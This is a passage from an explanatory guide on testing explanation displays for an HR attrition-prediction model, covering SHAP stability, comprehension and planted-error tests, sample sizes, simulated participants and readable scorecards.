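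| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | Methods that divide the score layer by layer |

The company's software uses SHAP, so the analyst varies the comparison group and the treatment of absent features. The analyst also runs LIME on the same employees and has the vendor retrain the model 20 times. Age and length of service often swap places in the rankings, and only 74 per cent of employees get the same main reason from at least 18 of the 20 models. After the vendor merges age and length of service into one line, this rises to 91 per cent.

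Attributions may rightly change with the baseline, so the company does not require those numbers to match. It does require the display to show which comparison group was used.

To check the wording, software compares every displayed sentence with the numbers behind it. If none of 300 randomly chosen sentences gives the wrong direction for a factor's effect on the score, the true rate of such errors is probably below 1 per cent. A person then has to check whether the verbs describe the model's score or the employee. The vendor's sentence "Overtime is pushing Anna towards leaving" matches the sign of the SHAP value but makes a claim about Anna, so the company changes it to "The overtime on Anna's record raises her score, compared with all staff".

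### Why the display should not ship

The company now tests comprehension with 126 HR users from its own staff and from other customers of the vendor. Half see the scores and the display, and half see only the scores. Everyone answers ten questions, including these:

- Would this employee's score rise, fall or stay the same if her record showed ten hours of overtime instead of 20?
- Which would lower the score more, less overtime or a pay rise?
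- Does the software show that she would be more likely to stay if she worked less overtime?

Each question has the same right answer in both groups, and the analyst confirms the answers about scores by rerunning the model. This avoids a problem in the experiment with 410 HR managers, where the extra information on the screen could change which answer was right.

People who see only the scores get 6.1 questions right on average, compared with 5.2 for people who also see the display. Allowing for chance, the display probably lowers the average by between 0.2 and 1.6 correct answers.

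The two results are consistent. An analyst made the 170 correct predictions by applying a fixed rule to the sign of each number, but the advisers read the same numbers differently. Many subtracted 12 from the score, and many concluded that Anna would stay if she worked less. Without the display, they had relied on common sense about direction and had been more willing to say that they could not learn the rest from the software.

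The display should not ship, because the company bought it for the advisers, and they know less with it than with the score alone. An adviser who believes the software has found the cause might promise Anna shorter hours when she wanted a promotion. The gain of 5 points cannot make up for this, since users would benefit only if they read the display correctly.

The quiz matters because these advisers will repeat the reasons to employees and managers, so a false belief can do harm even when the choice of whom to invite is right. A display may still improve decisions when users misunderstand it, and a small decision test might be worth running for research.

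The company can use the wrong answers to decide how to change the display. If most users subtract SHAP values from the score, the company can replace those values with results the software has computed, such as "With 10 hours of overtime on her record instead of 20, her score would be 55 instead of 61". If most users draw conclusions about the employee, the display needs a sentence saying that the score cannot show what would make her stay. If the mistakes concern unusual records, the display needs a warning when a record is unusual.

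Showing information about the data can also help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model's training data. Those who saw information about both the model (feature importance and decision rules) and the quality of the data achieved more accurate models than those who saw only one of the two.

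Each redesigned display needs a new test, with new users and new questions, that compares it with showing the score alone. If a company tries five useless displays and accepts any that passes a test with a 5 per cent false-pass rate, it has a 23 per cent chance of accepting at least one. The company could also train its advisers to use the display, but it would then have to run the test on trained people and train every new adviser.

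### Decisions with planted errors

Once a redesigned display passes the comprehension test, advisers use it on closed cases from past years, so that mistakes during the test do not harm any employee. Each adviser gets 25 cases. In five of them, the tester has planted an error, such as recording a part-time employee's contract hours as zero, and has checked that it makes the score badly wrong. Some of these scores should be extreme, because a model can be highly confident when it is wrong. Katakam's neural networks had an average confidence of about 94 per cent on the rows they misclassified.

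One group of advisers sees only the score, and another also sees the software's explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also testing how much a human explanation helps, so a third group could see a two-line note from a colleague who has read the record. If the notes help more than the software's explanations, the company may do better to pay for more time to read records.

Trust ratings cannot replace these counts. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or may have to rely on one they do not trust. In their review of 22 studies, they judged that measures to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven cases, a negative effect in five, and no effect or an unclear one in six. An employer therefore can't assume that an explanation will help because it looks sensible, and needs to compare results with the group that sees no explanation.

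### After an update

The company keeps the 200 changed records and reruns them whenever the vendor updates the model. In a few hours, software can repeat the wording check and most of the other tests that don't involve users. The comprehension and decision tests are too expensive to repeat every month, so the company repeats them only when the display changes or when the reasons change noticeably, such as when a new feature often comes first.

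Between updates, the company counts how often advisers overrule the score and how often each reason appears for men, women, and full-time and part-time staff. If the software relies on a language model that another company runs, that model may change without notice, so the company should also rerun some of the records every week.

The employer should also keep the validation results. The National Law Review article reports that a separate US proposal would end the guidelines' requirement to keep validation documents, but that a general rule on keeping personnel records would remain. It also reports that missing hiring records have contributed to recent settlements.

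### How many cases and how many people

The gain from 160 to 170 correct predictions could be real or due to chance, depending on how often the attributions and the colleague were right about the same cases.

| Only the attribution right | Only the colleague right | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 10 | 10% |
| 40 | 30 | 28% |

All three rows fit the totals of 170 and 160, so the analyst has to record both predictions for each case. In the second and third situations, the analyst should also test several hundred more employees. Testing ten features on each of 20 employees would be less useful, because results for the same person tend to be similar.

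For the comprehension test, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the users' scores and *δ* is the smallest difference worth finding. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With a standard deviation of two questions, detecting a difference of one question takes 63 people per group, which is where the company's 126 came from. Detecting half a question would take about 250 per group.

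Few employers have that many HR staff. A smaller company can test each person twice, once with the display and once without, using two sets of questions and varying the order. If the two scores are moderately correlated across people (0.5), about 32 people are enough to detect a difference of one question.

Suppose advisers in the decision test overrule 40 per cent of the planted errors when they see no explanation, and the company wants to detect a rise to 60 per cent when they see one. It would need about 95 advisers per group if each saw one planted error, or about 35 if each saw five and the correlation between judgments by the same person was about 0.2.

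Averages over all employees can hide failures for some of them. The company's 170 correct predictions could be made up like this:

| | Attributions | Common-sense guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff (160 tests) | 146 (91%) | 128 (80%) |
| Part-time staff (40 tests) | 24 (60%) | 32 (80%) |

The explanation would then be worse than guesswork for part-time staff, most of whom are women in many companies. Even with only 40 tests, a result of 60 per cent means the true rate is unlikely to be above about 74 per cent. The analyst should choose the groups in advance, because looking through dozens of them afterwards will turn up some bad results by chance. The analyst should also test a higher proportion of people in small groups than in large ones.

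### Who should run the tests

The vendor has to run the tests that involve retraining, because customers rarely have access to the training software. But the vendor has an incentive to choose the baseline, cases and pass marks that suit its product. The employer or an outside tester should therefore choose the cases and rerun a sample through the employer's own account. Researchers who test their own inventions, as Katakam did, face a similar conflict of interest.

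The employer is better placed to run the comprehension and decision tests because it knows what its advisers do. Someone outside the team that bought the software should mark the answers. Small employers could ask the vendor to recruit HR users from several customers and to publish the questions as well as the results. If a vendor refuses to allow any access for testing, the employer should treat the explanations as unvalidated and not display them.

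In *Unlocking HR potential*, Durak recommends a different division of labour, in which data scientists apply the techniques and HR leaders interpret and use the results. This assumes that HR leaders will interpret the results correctly, which the comprehension test has to establish.

### Simulated participants

Recruiting people to test explanations is expensive, so a vendor might want language models to answer the questions instead. Kenny and colleagues had 14 language models take adapted versions of five experiments on explanations for which they already had human results. They checked only whether each model ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had. The average agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

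| Human study | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| How likely people were to watch a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learning to predict alcohol-limit decisions | 0.71 |
| Classifying people by income with AI advice | 0.67 |
| Improving a model's training data | 0.57 |
| Willingness to follow advice after a refused loan | 0.51 |

In Warren and colleagues' experiment on alcohol limits, people predicted best with counterfactual explanations, next best with causal ones and worst with none. Eight of the 14 models reproduced that order exactly, more than the one in six expected by chance. But the causal group in the human experiment did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the human order may be partly due to chance.

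Three of the five comparisons involved only three conditions, so agreement could only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 unless there were ties. A random order would give a positive value half the time. On improving training data, two of the 14 models had an agreement of −0.5.

Kenny and colleagues explain when a ranking can be right although the scores are wrong. Two badly adjusted thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors differ by less than the rooms do. In symbols, the order of explanations *i* and *j* is safe if

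$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

where *μ* is the average human score and *ε* is the simulation's error.

In the company's comprehension test, people averaged 5.2 with the display and 6.1 without it. Language models are good at reading numbers, so suppose they score 1.5 points too high with the display and 0.3 too high without it. Their averages would be 6.7 and 6.4, so the display would appear to improve comprehension when it actually reduced it. Running the simulation more often would not correct this. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 simulated responses recovered 93 per cent of the comparisons in a model's own full ranking, but that measures the stability of the model's ranking, not whether people would agree with it.

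None of the five human studies involved HR staff, and Kenny and colleagues do not expect simulations to replace user testing. A vendor could reasonably use simulations to narrow ten draft displays to two, or to find ambiguous questions before testing with people, but simulations cannot show that a display passes.

### A readable model instead

The company could also replace the software with a model that people can read directly. Here is a scorecard for the same purpose:

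| Employee's record | Points |
|---|---|
| Every employee | 10 |
| Less than two years' service | +20 |
| More than 15 hours of overtime a month | +15 |
| No pay rise in two years | +15 |

An employee to whom every row applies scores 60. An adviser can subtract the 15 points for overtime and correctly tell her that she would score 45 without it. An additive model is more flexible because it has a curve for each feature, which can show, for instance, that the risk rises for three years and then falls. The known-answers and changed-records steps are then almost unnecessary, because the display shows the model itself.

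The other validation steps are still needed. Retraining can still move points between two correlated features, and the scorecard doesn't show whether Anna would stay if she worked less. Readers can also miss a model's mistakes even when they can see the whole model, as the apartment-price experiments showed.

Showing percentages can bring back the subtraction error. Many scorecards come from logistic regression, which adds up points and then converts the total into a probability. The same number of points can raise one employee's risk from 50 to 73 per cent and another's from 5 to 12.5 per cent. The display should therefore show points, or recalculate the percentage for each change.

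A scorecard also cannot show that two conditions matter only together, unless it has a row for the combination. A decision tree can represent such combinations, such as Durak's example of high job demands and low autonomy, but a tree with hundreds of branches is no longer readable. If a language model reads each CV and awards "leadership: 3 out of 5" before a simple scorecard adds up the points, the scorecard does not explain how the model chose those scores.

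Durak describes readable models as both accurate and transparent but offers no tests, so the company can run its own. If 56 of the 200 people with the highest scorecard totals resigned, compared with 60 of the 200 ranked highest by the software, the difference could easily be chance and the scorecard would be the better choice. If only 40 resigned, the company would have to decide whether finding 20 more leavers justified using a model whose reasons its advisers cannot yet interpret correctly. An employer should build a readable model early in any case, because it provides a demanding simple rule to compare against in the prediction step.

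### Evidence and judgement

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide the evaluation of explanations into three levels, which cover five of the nine steps completely and most of a sixth.

| Level | People and task | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally-grounded | No people, only a formal measure that stands in for quality | Known answers, changed records, repetition, most of wording |
| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | Comprehension |
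| Application-grounded | People doing the real task or part of it | Decisions |

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. The experiments with HR professionals described earlier did not test whether explanations that predict score changes well also help recruiters or advisers. Good results on the first level therefore justify moving on to the second but do not replace it. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow tests with laypeople on simplified tasks, but an employer making a claim about HR advisers should test HR advisers.

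The case for validating predictions comes from long practice in personnel selection. Each of the four steps that don't involve users targets a fault that researchers have demonstrated in proofs, computational tests or measurements of real narratives. The study of 410 HR managers directly supports the comprehension step, while the evidence for the decision step comes mostly from studies of laypeople and students. The monitoring step is based on evidence that attributions and scores can change when a vendor retrains or replaces a model.

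The order of the steps, the pass marks and the use of a colleague's common sense as the standard to beat are all matters of judgement, though 85 per cent would mean little without some such standard. An employer that can carry out only three steps should check the prediction, the changed records and comprehension. In the example, those three would have been enough to prevent the display from being shown to advisers.
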